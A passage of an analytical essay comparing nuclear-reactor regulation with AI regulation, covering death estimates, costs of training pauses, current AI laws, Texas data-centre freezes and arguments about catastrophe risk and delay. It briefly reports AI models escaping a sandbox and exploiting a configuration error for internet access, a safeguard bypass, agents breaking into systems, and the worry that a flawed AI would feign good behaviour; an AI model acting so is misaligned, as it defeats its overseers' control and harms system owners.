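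If lighter rules had given the United States the 50 extra reactors, for a total of 150, but had also raised each reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident by one in 1,000, the country would have had about six more severe accidents over 40 years. Those accidents would have killed about 14,000 people if each was as deadly as Fukushima, or 96,000 if each killed the 16,000 that Cardis and colleagues predict for Chernobyl. Both totals are well below the 260,000 lives saved if the extra reactors replaced mostly coal, but the higher one is more than twice the 44,000 saved if they replaced gas. Six accidents as expensive as Fukushima would also have cost more than $1 trillion. If the added risk was only one in 10,000, the expected number of extra accidents falls to 0.6, and the extra reactors would have saved far more lives than the accidents took, whichever fuel they replaced.

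Critics such as Cohen and Crawford accept containment buildings but object to later additions that they say did little for safety. If they are right, leaving those out would have added little risk, and regulators gave up tens of thousands of lives or more for a small gain in safety. Nobody has measured how much each addition reduced the risk. The claim that regulation led to a loss of life is therefore strong for the rules that did least for safety, and weak for the early ones that kept radioactive material inside the plant.

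### A large loss does not show who caused it

None of these estimates of deaths depends on why the reactors were missing, because the smoke from a replacement coal or gas plant is just as harmful whether a regulator or cheap gas closed the reactor. Lang says the causes are beyond the scope of his paper, although he suspects the root causes were fear of nuclear power and the government's response to it. Germany's reactors closed because politicians decided to abandon nuclear power, not because a safety agency had made them too expensive to run. In the United States, Merrifield (2020), a former NRC commissioner, told a House committee that many recent closures were due to cheap gas, subsidised renewable power or both.

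Regulation caused only the deaths that would have been avoided if lighter rules had let more reactors open. If ten of the 50 imaginary American reactors would have opened under lighter rules, and the other 40 failed because of weak demand, high interest rates and bad management, regulation accounts for about 52,000 of the 260,000 deaths. That is still a terrible death toll for rules that added little safety. The other 208,000 deaths would be a reason to subsidise reactors or clean up coal plants sooner, but not evidence of how cautious regulation affects a new technology.

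## Could AI be stalled by regulation as reactors are said to have been?

For AI to repeat the nuclear story exactly, governments would have to keep changing the rules for AI developers, forcing companies to stop large training runs (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model) partway through. These stops would make AI more expensive than paying people to do the same work. Engineers would then leave for other jobs, and the industry would lose the knowledge needed to build large models affordably, so repealing the rules would not bring it back.

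Similar things happened with reactors. Crews rebuilt half-finished plants to meet new rules, and utilities kept their coal plants instead of replacing them with reactors. By the time work began at Vogtle in Georgia, the experienced welders and managers had gone.

Someone can reject the forecast for AI and still believe that regulation badly damaged nuclear power. Defenders of that view say that activists deliberately used regulation to raise costs. They say activists also attached a stigma to the industry, which went on the defensive and stopped innovating, and that cost studies don't measure this harm. The activists had allies in Congress, which in 1994 ended research on the Integral Fast Reactor, an experimental design that would have recycled its own fuel. Senator John Kerry led the opposition to it. Defenders concede that few countries have built reactors and that those countries differ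 in many ways, so the record will always allow several explanations. Their point about stigma matters for AI because a technology can become unpopular even if delay adds very little to its costs.

### Stopping partway

| | Large American reactor | Frontier AI model | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build | About ten years for plants begun in the 1970s | Weeks or months for the main training run | Roughly one to three years |
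| Money spent before any income | Billions of dollars | More than $100 million for GPT-4, and far more for some later models | Up to tens of billions of dollars |
| Cost of the same output | Rose four to five times in a decade, after inflation | Falls quickly | Falls as chips improve |
| Main substitutes | Coal and gas plants, which supply identical electricity | People, ordinary software and older models | Data centres elsewhere |
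| Uses | One | Thousands | Any large computation |
| Moving abroad | Impossible | Easy, if chips are available there | Possible only before construction |

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, both times by its own decision. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause that the company says lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause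 over security concerns*).

A pause like this costs little compared with the delays at reactors. Training software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, so a company that stops can restart from the last copy and lose perhaps a few hours of work. The main expense is idle chips. If the chips cost $4 billion and lose their value over five years, an 11-day pause wastes about $24 million, or less if the company can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

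But OpenAI was itself harmed by the delay and could decide when to restart, so its 11 days are a poor guide to how long an agency would take. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, the AEC nearly stopped licensing reactors for about a year and a half. If a government stopped AI training for that long, rivals elsewhere would overtake the company, and the saved copy would be worth very little.

Some rules could also force AI developers to redo finished work. Suppose a company trains a model on millions of books, and a court or legislature then decides that the company had no right to use them. Engineers have no reliable way to remove a book's influence from a finished model, so the company might have to retrain the model from scratch. A rule about testing or reporting would do much less damage, because the company could comply without changing what it had already built.

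### Would rules make AI too expensive?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $60 per million of output. In July 2024 it released GPT-4o mini, which scored nearly as well on common tests, for 15 cents and 60 cents. The price of roughly the same ability fell by at least 99 percent in 16 months. If regulation had doubled the price of GPT-4o mini, the model would still have cost about 98 percent less than GPT-4.

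Reactor costs were already rising before most of the new rules arrived, so the rules added to an existing rise. AI costs are falling rapidly, and a rule would have to outweigh that fall before customers noticed it. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, however, because AI companies may be selling below cost to win customers, as General Electric did with Oyster Creek.

AI's costs could also rise by a larger percentage than a reactor's before the alternative became cheaper. Once a reactor cost 20 to 40 percent more to build than a coal plant, a utility did better with coal. If an AI system does a task for $2 that would take a person an hour at $40, rules would have to raise its cost more than twentyfold to make the person cheaper. The margin is much narrower where someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, has to check all of the system's work.

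The closest substitute for a new frontier model is often last year's model. If regulation kept the new one off the market, most customers would keep using the old one. Strict rules could therefore stop progress at the frontier while businesses continued to find uses for the models they already had. Similarly, existing American nuclear plants kept running for decades after orders for new ones stopped.

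AI is also harder to stall because it has many uses. If regulators kept it out of medicine, developers could still sell it to programmers and accountants, whereas a reactor's owner has only electricity to sell. This advantage disappears if a rule applies to the model itself, because such a rule affects every use at once.

Investment has not slowed so far. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in the previous year. In Census Bureau surveys, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent within eight months. Existing rules have not stopped the boom, but a stall could still come later. Utilities expected demand for electricity to keep growing as it had, so they ordered a record number of reactors just before orders collapsed. AI companies could make the same mistake about demand for computing. If they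 did, and new AI laws arrived in the same years, people might blame the laws for cancellations that would have happened anyway.

### Skills and borders

The skills that American reactor builders lost were hard to recover because they came mostly from practical experience. Korean and Chinese builders had that experience, but it was of limited help at a site in Georgia. AI expertise is easier to recover. Researchers publish many of their methods, and some companies release models that anyone can download. A country that banned large training runs for ten years would lose its best engineers and have to rebuild its teams, but after lifting the ban it could start from foreign models and run them on better chips than it had before.

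Because AI is easy to move, regulation is less likely to stall it worldwide and more likely to stall it in a single country. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. Chinese developers, for example, have rented restricted American chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 to address this loophole. If American rules drove frontier developers abroad, the world would still have AI, but the United States would lose much of the industry and most of its influence over how safely companies built AI.

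Moving abroad does not always free a company from regulation. European law applies to models sold in the European Union wherever their developers are based, so an American company can avoid it only by giving up European customers. A company that leaves the United States could also lose access to the best chips, whose export the American government controls.

### What developers must do in December 2026

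An American utility needed the government's permission to build a reactor, but neither the European Union nor the United States requires a company to get permission to train a frontier model. Their laws mostly require developers to test their models, publish information about them and report serious problems.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. It can also order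 a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need approval before releasing one.

California's AI law took effect in January 2026 and covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

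Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would use California's threshold for computation. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and take control in January, so the bill could change again.

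The federal government came closest to licensing a model in June 2026, and it needed no new law to do so. On June 12, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department placed export controls on both. A company the government called a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but suspended access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the dispute took both models offline for users worldwide.

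The department lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default."

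This episode resembles a backfit more than anything in the AI Act does. Officials stopped a finished product over a problem they learned of after its launch, and no published standard set out in advance what would satisfy them. A developer who fears another such order has a reason to delay a launch or talk to officials first, even though no law requires either. But the order restricted access to the models rather than their training, and it lasted less than three weeks. The government could also point to a specific flaw, so this was not precaution in the strong sense.

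### Licences for models

The claim that the nuclear case applies to AI becomes much stronger if governments begin to license models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above some level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body later that year. In November 2026 a business group, the Leadership Now Project, said the government should have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Congress has adopted none of these proposals.

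Slow licensing could hurt AI more than it hurt reactors, because a reactor is still useful after a two-year delay and a frontier model may not be. In 1970, the average wait for a reactor construction permit was about 18 months. A review of that length starting in March 2023 would have delayed GPT-4's release until September 2024. By then, OpenAI had in fact released two successors that were cheaper to use.

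The damage would depend on whether a company could keep working during the review. Suppose each generation of models takes a year to develop and 18 months to review. Without reviews, the company would release ten generations in ten years. If it can develop the next generation while it waits for approval, it will release eight. If it must wait for approval before starting the next one, it will release only four. A licence to train would therefore slow progress much more than a licence to release, unless the reviews were very quick.

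Medicine is probably a better comparison for this risk than nuclear power. A new drug, like a model, is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and a regulator can keep it from patients after most of the work is done. Critics of slow approval often cite vaccines and argue that deliberately infecting volunteers in trials could show sooner whether a vaccine works.

However, requiring approval before release doesn't always stall an industry. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security review, which covers political content as well as safety, before they offer certain generative AI services to the public. Chinese companies have still become leading producers of open models. But the Chinese rules apply to public services rather than to training, and the government wants the industry to grow, so a different licensing system could still stall progress.

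### Fifty sets of rules

American developers more often complain about differing state laws. In March 2025 Neil Chilson and Josh Smith of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, warned the White House of a "patchwork of conflicting overregulation". In *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they counted more than 700 state AI bills under consideration and said nobody knew how to implement the law that Colorado had passed. By the end of the year, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, legislators had introduced 1,134 bills and states had enacted 131 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

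The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden. Many deal with narrow subjects such as deepfakes, and a company can ignore most of the thousand that failed. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow, so the estimate isn't evidence that state laws slow adoption.

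Colorado's experience counts against the idea that AI rules only tighten. In May 2026 the state replaced its AI law with a lighter one based on consumer notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the change removed important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a frontier AI bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

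Chilson and Smith also warn that lawsuits against model developers would hurt small and open-source ones most, because large companies can better afford legal and compliance costs. A rule that costs $50 million to comply with would cost 50 cents per user for a model with 100 million users and $500 per user for a model with 100,000. Legislators have tried to avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the Utah bill used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. At 400 trillion useful calculations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach that threshold, so a typical start-up would not cross it.

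These thresholds don't help small companies with laws about how people use AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 1 panel in Washington where CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect to do so. He said some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. Alan Butler of the privacy group replied that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Both proposals would reduce the conflict between state laws, but a strict national rule could still be expensive for small firms and might leave fewer competitors in the market. The largest developers could continue to grow, however, so it would not cause a stall like the one in reactor construction.

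### Data centres

Frontier AI also depends on data centres, which share many of the reactor's weaknesses. A large one costs billions of dollars, needs a grid connection, and can't be moved once built. Neighbours can see and hear it, and often don't want it.

Delay can be more expensive for a finished data centre than for a reactor. SpaceX is planning a $24 billion data centre in south Texas. If two-thirds of the money goes on chips that lose their value over five years, each day of delay after completion would cost about $9 million in lost chip value and, at 10 percent interest, $6.6 million in financing. Together, these are more than twice the daily interest on a reactor of the same value. But an owner who expects a delay can postpone buying the chips or send them to another site.

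In 2025 Chilson and Smith recommended Texas as a model for the rest of the country because it connected new power plants to its grid much faster than other regions. Seventeen months later, on August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data centre that wanted to connect (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT immediately stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more begin drawing power and delayed Batch Zero, its first study of large new customers as a group.

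The state had a practical reason for caution. The requests came to more than five times the Texas grid's record demand of just over 90 gigawatts, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). Nobody expected companies to build everything they applied for, since developers often apply in several places and build in one. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from the study.

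The order allowed data centres already drawing power to keep running. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, found that ERCOT had already planned to audit several of the proposals, and that the governor had changed the timetable and added requirements. The pause delayed some projects that were ready to connect, but most of the 474 gigawatts would not have been ready that year under any rules.

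Abbott added a second pause on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Some construction permits got through anyway, and the agency shut down its electronic filing system and made companies apply on paper. On November 3 Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. The agency resumed issuing permits on November 16. One of the first went to the SpaceX project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

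The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections, although many people thought the freeze had ended. A developer could therefore get permission to build a data centre without knowing when it could switch the computers on. Utilities faced a similar problem under two-stage reactor licensing. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and the utility commission is due to discuss them a week later. Hinojosa takes office in January and could extend the pause.

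Companies can respond by building in other states, which reactor owners with local customers could not do, but this will help less if opposition spreads. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes Democrats and Republicans fighting projects across Texas over electricity, pollution and water. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. If several large states stopped approvals for years, AI companies would have fewer chips to train and run their models on, and progress would probably slow.

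These restrictions are the best support for the transfer claim, but they are weak evidence against precautionary AI regulation. Texas stopped the projects because of their demands on the grid and their effects on nearby communities, and the same reasons would apply to cryptocurrency mining. The Calvert Cliffs ruling likewise had little to do with reactor safety. Even if a government repealed every rule about the safety of AI models, a data centre could still have to wait for electricity.

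## Does the possibility of an AI catastrophe defeat the comparison?

Even if strict rules would slow AI as badly as their critics fear, the loss might be worth accepting if AI could kill everyone, which no reactor could have done. Scott Alexander makes this reply to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He agrees that the campaign against nuclear power did great harm, and thinks limits on housing and medical research have done similar harm. He says building reactors at full speed might have caused one or two more Chernobyls but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. He still thinks AI needs different treatment because it could kill everyone.

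### How a good bet can ruin a gambler

Alexander's argument is based on the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much money to stake on a favourable bet. In his example, a gambler starts with $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin flip that pays even money. She guesses right 75 percent of the time, so each dollar she stakes becomes $1.50 on average.

If she bets everything on each flip, her average after five flips is about $7,600, the highest of any strategy. But that average comes from a 24 percent chance of $32,000 and a 76 percent chance of nothing. After 50 flips, her chance of having any money left is about one in 1.8 million.

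Kelly's rule picks the stake that makes her money grow fastest in the long run. If she stakes a fraction f of her money and wins with probability p, each win multiplies her money by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Her average growth rate per flip is:

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2p − 1, or half her money when p is 75 percent. Staking half gives her a lower average after five flips, about $3,050, but she will probably have at least $2,500. Even five losses in a row would leave her $31 to start again with.

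Alexander thinks science and technology are a very good bet. Society lost on leaded petrol, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but it mostly recovered and could keep betting. He says that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything. He imagines ten new technologies, each with a 50 percent chance of going badly. If all ten are like nuclear power, some people die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance, but if all ten are like AI, humanity survives only if every one goes well, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

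He chose 50 percent for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If each technology had a 5 percent chance of destroying the world, humanity would have a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten. At 0.1 percent each, it would have a 99 percent chance.

### Where AI differs from the coin

Kelly's formula can't determine how much risk from AI is acceptable. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a gambler who followed the rule exactly would refuse any chance of losing everything, however small. Alexander doesn't go that far. He points out that the first vaccination had a tiny chance of creating a germ that killed everyone, and he agrees with Aaronson that a world that never tries to build AI would be depressing. He therefore needs another way to decide how much risk of ruin to accept.

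The rule also assumes that the gambler can choose the size of her stake. Some of Alexander's readers objected that AI developers can do this too, by building one model, seeing how it goes, and then building a stronger one. This approach works if small failures give warning of large ones. But Alexander fears that a flawed AI would pretend to work well until it could do the most damage. If he is right, a long run of models that seemed to work well would be no evidence that the next one was safe.

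Unlike a gambler who declines a bet, humanity would still face risks from wars and pandemics if it didn't build AI, and AI might help to prevent them.

### When does a delay pay?

A simple calculation can replace the Kelly rule. Suppose safe AI would bring the same benefits every year for T years, and a catastrophe would eliminate all of them. A delay of d years loses about d years of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than d ÷ T. If T is 1,000, a one-year delay has to lower the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to less than 4.9 percent.

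That looks like an easy test, but the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Cut in probability needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None (one-year delay, 1,000 years of benefits) | 0.1 |
| A catastrophe forfeits 100 years of benefits | 1 |
| A catastrophe forfeits a million years of benefits | 0.0001 |
| Each year's benefits count 3 percent less than the year before's | about 3 |
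| Older models provide half the benefits during the delay | 0.05 |
| AI would also remove a 0.1 percent yearly risk of some other catastrophe | 0.2 |
| The delay has a one in ten chance of lasting 30 years | about 0.4 |

The nuclear record matters most for the last row. Nobody planned the 34-year gap in American reactor approvals. Regulation was only one of its causes, so the one-in-ten figure is a guess. But anyone who proposes a short pause should allow for the chance that it will become a long one.

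A delay also can't remove more risk than there is, so if the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 percent, no one-year delay can pass the 0.1-point test. On the other hand, the calculation counts only the lost benefits of AI. A catastrophe would also deprive people of the lives they would have had without AI, and counting those lives makes delay easier to justify.

A badly designed delay could even raise the risk. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), lists ways a pause could backfire in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Work could move to less careful developers or to military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and harder to control. Rules could also add costs and slow useful applications without reducing the real danger,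 as critics say happened with reactors. Suppose a one-year pause is equally likely to cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points or to raise it by 0.3. The average cut is 0.05 points, too little to pass the test.

### Who bears the delay?

Bostrom's paper is also the most careful argument that delay costs lives. He considers only people who are alive now, of whom about 170,000 die every day. He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live on average if they kept a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying each year. If building it now has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as:

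(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

Those limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom then works out how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year.

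| Risk if launched now | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

A short wait is enough if safety research progresses quickly, but if progress is very slow, waiting gains little unless the risk is extreme. Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly until they have the technology, then perhaps pause briefly before using it widely, because they can learn most about its safety by testing the real system.

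Bostrom's simple model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5 percent. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a one-year delay has to cut that risk by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile at the model's death rate, but by about 0.6 points at the actual rate. The difference would shrink over a longer delay, as people aged.

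Both figures are based on the assumption that superintelligence would rejuvenate everyone almost at once. But new medicines have to be tested, manufactured and made available to patients. If AI would have prevented only 1 percent of the deaths in the year of delay, the delay would lead to about 620,000 deaths. Cutting the chance of extinction by less than 0.01 percentage points would save as many lives on average.

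The right length of delay also differs from person to person. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, an old woman with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year gains from a year's wait only if it cuts that risk by nearly 5 percentage points, while a healthy 20-year-old gains even if the cut is tiny. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a government that prioritises the worst-off should therefore favour a shorter delay. These groups resemble the people who breathed coal smoke while officials protected others from reactors.

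Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled by Bostrom's paper. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says he has left them for a later paper, but including them could reverse his conclusion, as the million-year row in the first table suggests. Haggstrom also thinks few people would accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

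The objection about consent weakens the comparison with surgery, because a patient decides about her own body, whereas a few companies would be deciding for everybody. But a majority that voted to wait would also be deciding for the people who will die in the meantime, so consent doesn't settle the matter as clearly as Haggstrom suggests.

The people who build AI may also accept more risk than the public should. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks. An ageing executive could therefore rationally launch a system that humanity would do better to delay.

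### How likely is a catastrophe?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest at the race between AI companies. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, and considered the risk from current models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said 10 percent did not seem unreasonable but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

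Forecasters give much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, for probabilities that it can later score. In late spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10 percent of the world's population. Insider.gr gives the medians in a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

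| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everyone will die within ten years is at least five times the median expert's estimate of the chance that a tenth of people will die by 2050. Some of the difference comes from who answers. Most people who go to a summit on existential risks are already worried about them. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend one gave a median chance of 25 percent that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future by 2100.

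Surveys of AI researchers have the opposite problem, because those who find the questions silly may not answer. In one large survey, half the respondents gave extinction or a similarly severe outcome a chance of 5 percent or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he refused to take part because many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that her team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and found that they were mostly not concerned. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The two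 results are compatible, because someone can want a slowdown without expecting extinction.

Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of faster nuclear licensing, doubts that these numbers mean anything. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. In the same article, Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, says it would be hard to make a deadly virus even with a good design. The sequence, temperature and order of the steps all have to be right, and he thinks the attempt would probably fail.

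Reactor engineers had much better data for estimating risk than AI forecasters have. In 1975 a study for the NRC, led by Norman Rasmussen, combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators and estimated that an American reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting its core each year. Up to 2011, cores melted worldwide at about seven times the estimated rate, though the record includes Soviet and Japanese plants that the study did not cover. Nobody has comparable failure rates for superintelligence, so an estimate of a 2 percent or 10 percent chance of catastrophe could be wrong by far more than a factor of seven, in either direction.

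In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without authorisation. These incidents show that agents can pursue a task by harmful means their developers never approved, but they do not show that agents could wipe out humanity or that future systems would try.

The risk estimates still matter when deciding whether to delay. Suppose a year of safety work would remove a tenth of the risk. A one-year delay then passes the 0.1-point test if the risk is above 1 percent. If only people now alive count, and AI would rejuvenate them all, the risk must be above about 6 percent. At a risk of 3 percent, two people who agreed on every fact could disagree about the delay because only one of them counted future generations.

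The claim that slowing down would reduce the risk is also partly guesswork. The institute's optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that the risk would be much lower if AI advanced more slowly and society had time to adapt. Their probabilities roughly doubled when the institute asked them to assume rapid progress. But some of that increase may be due not to society being less prepared but to dangerous systems arriving sooner, which leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong.

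Alexander's argument is serious at any of these median estimates, but it applies only to rules that might prevent a catastrophe. A small chance of extinction is no reason to restrict deepfakes or require age checks, so anyone defending those rules against the nuclear comparison needs other arguments.

### Does every technology have a special case?

The activists who fought reactors also thought their case was special. They said that radiation was invisible and could harm people not yet born, and that nuclear waste would stay dangerous for thousands of years. People could never learn from past mistakes if anyone could dismiss them by calling a technology unique.

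Alexander expects this objection. He imagines Osama bin Laden opening a lab to make a supervirus and protesting that exaggerated fears of technology have killed more people than technology has. Alexander says the right answer is "yes, but you are Osama bin Laden, and this is a supervirus lab." Knowledge of a particular case can outweigh technology's general record. But the example relies on common knowledge of what bin Laden wanted and what viruses do, and nobody knows nearly as much about future AI.

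In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) argues that people who fear AI assume it is an exception without showing that it is. When sceptics point out that humans have controlled rebellious populations for thousands of years, the reply is that superintelligence will be more capable and more alien. When they point out that shortages of computing power hold back progress, the reply is that a smarter system will find a way around them. AgentMa says no evidence could refute a claim about a system that doesn't exist yet, and that this is why well-informed people can look at the same facts and put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent. Historians still disagree about the causes of events for which they have full archives, so AgentMa expects armchair predictions about an unprecedented technology to be even less reliable.

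This is a good criticism of anyone who is nearly certain of disaster. It is less convincing against someone who puts the risk at a few percent, because that person doesn't need to be sure that AI is different. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude method that uses only the historical record, estimates the chance that the next case will be a disaster after n safe ones as 1 ÷ (n + 2). If humanity has developed 100 major technologies without a global catastrophe, the next one has about a 1 percent chance of causing one. With 10,000 technologies, the chance is about 0.01 percent. So even someone who relies on history alone has to decide which inventions are similar enough to AI to count.

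Some of the claims about AI are also easier to test than AgentMa allows. In May 2026, the essay said that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then does the same. In September, according to Financial Express, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that internal results had made him more confident that progress could lead to it. A company's account of its own unpublished results is weak evidence. But stronger results could come, or progress could stall, and either should change people's estimates.

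In a comment under the original posting of *But AI is Different*, an account that identifies itself as an AI agent points out that the argument applies equally to people who are confident that AI will be like earlier technologies. If neither side can justify its confidence, the account argues, everyone should be very uncertain, and uncertainty about such high stakes favours caution. The last step needs more support, because people should also be uncertain about whether a given restriction would make AI safer.

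A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, so the Brookhaven scientists could estimate a worst case in the 1960s. Nobody can estimate one for AI, and this difference doesn't depend on guesses about superintelligence. The lack of a known upper limit doesn't make extinction likely, but regulators can't rule it out as they could for a reactor accident.

### Nuclear power and the bomb

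Alexander treats nuclear power as a technology whose failures are limited. Reactor accidents are limited, but nuclear power could also help countries build bombs. A large reactor produces roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, and international inspectors treat eight kilograms as enough for one weapon. A country has to separate the plutonium chemically from highly radioactive spent fuel before using it. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs.

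Civilian nuclear technology could help countries build nuclear weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely put off commercial reprocessing of spent fuel in the United States, partly to discourage other countries from separating plutonium.

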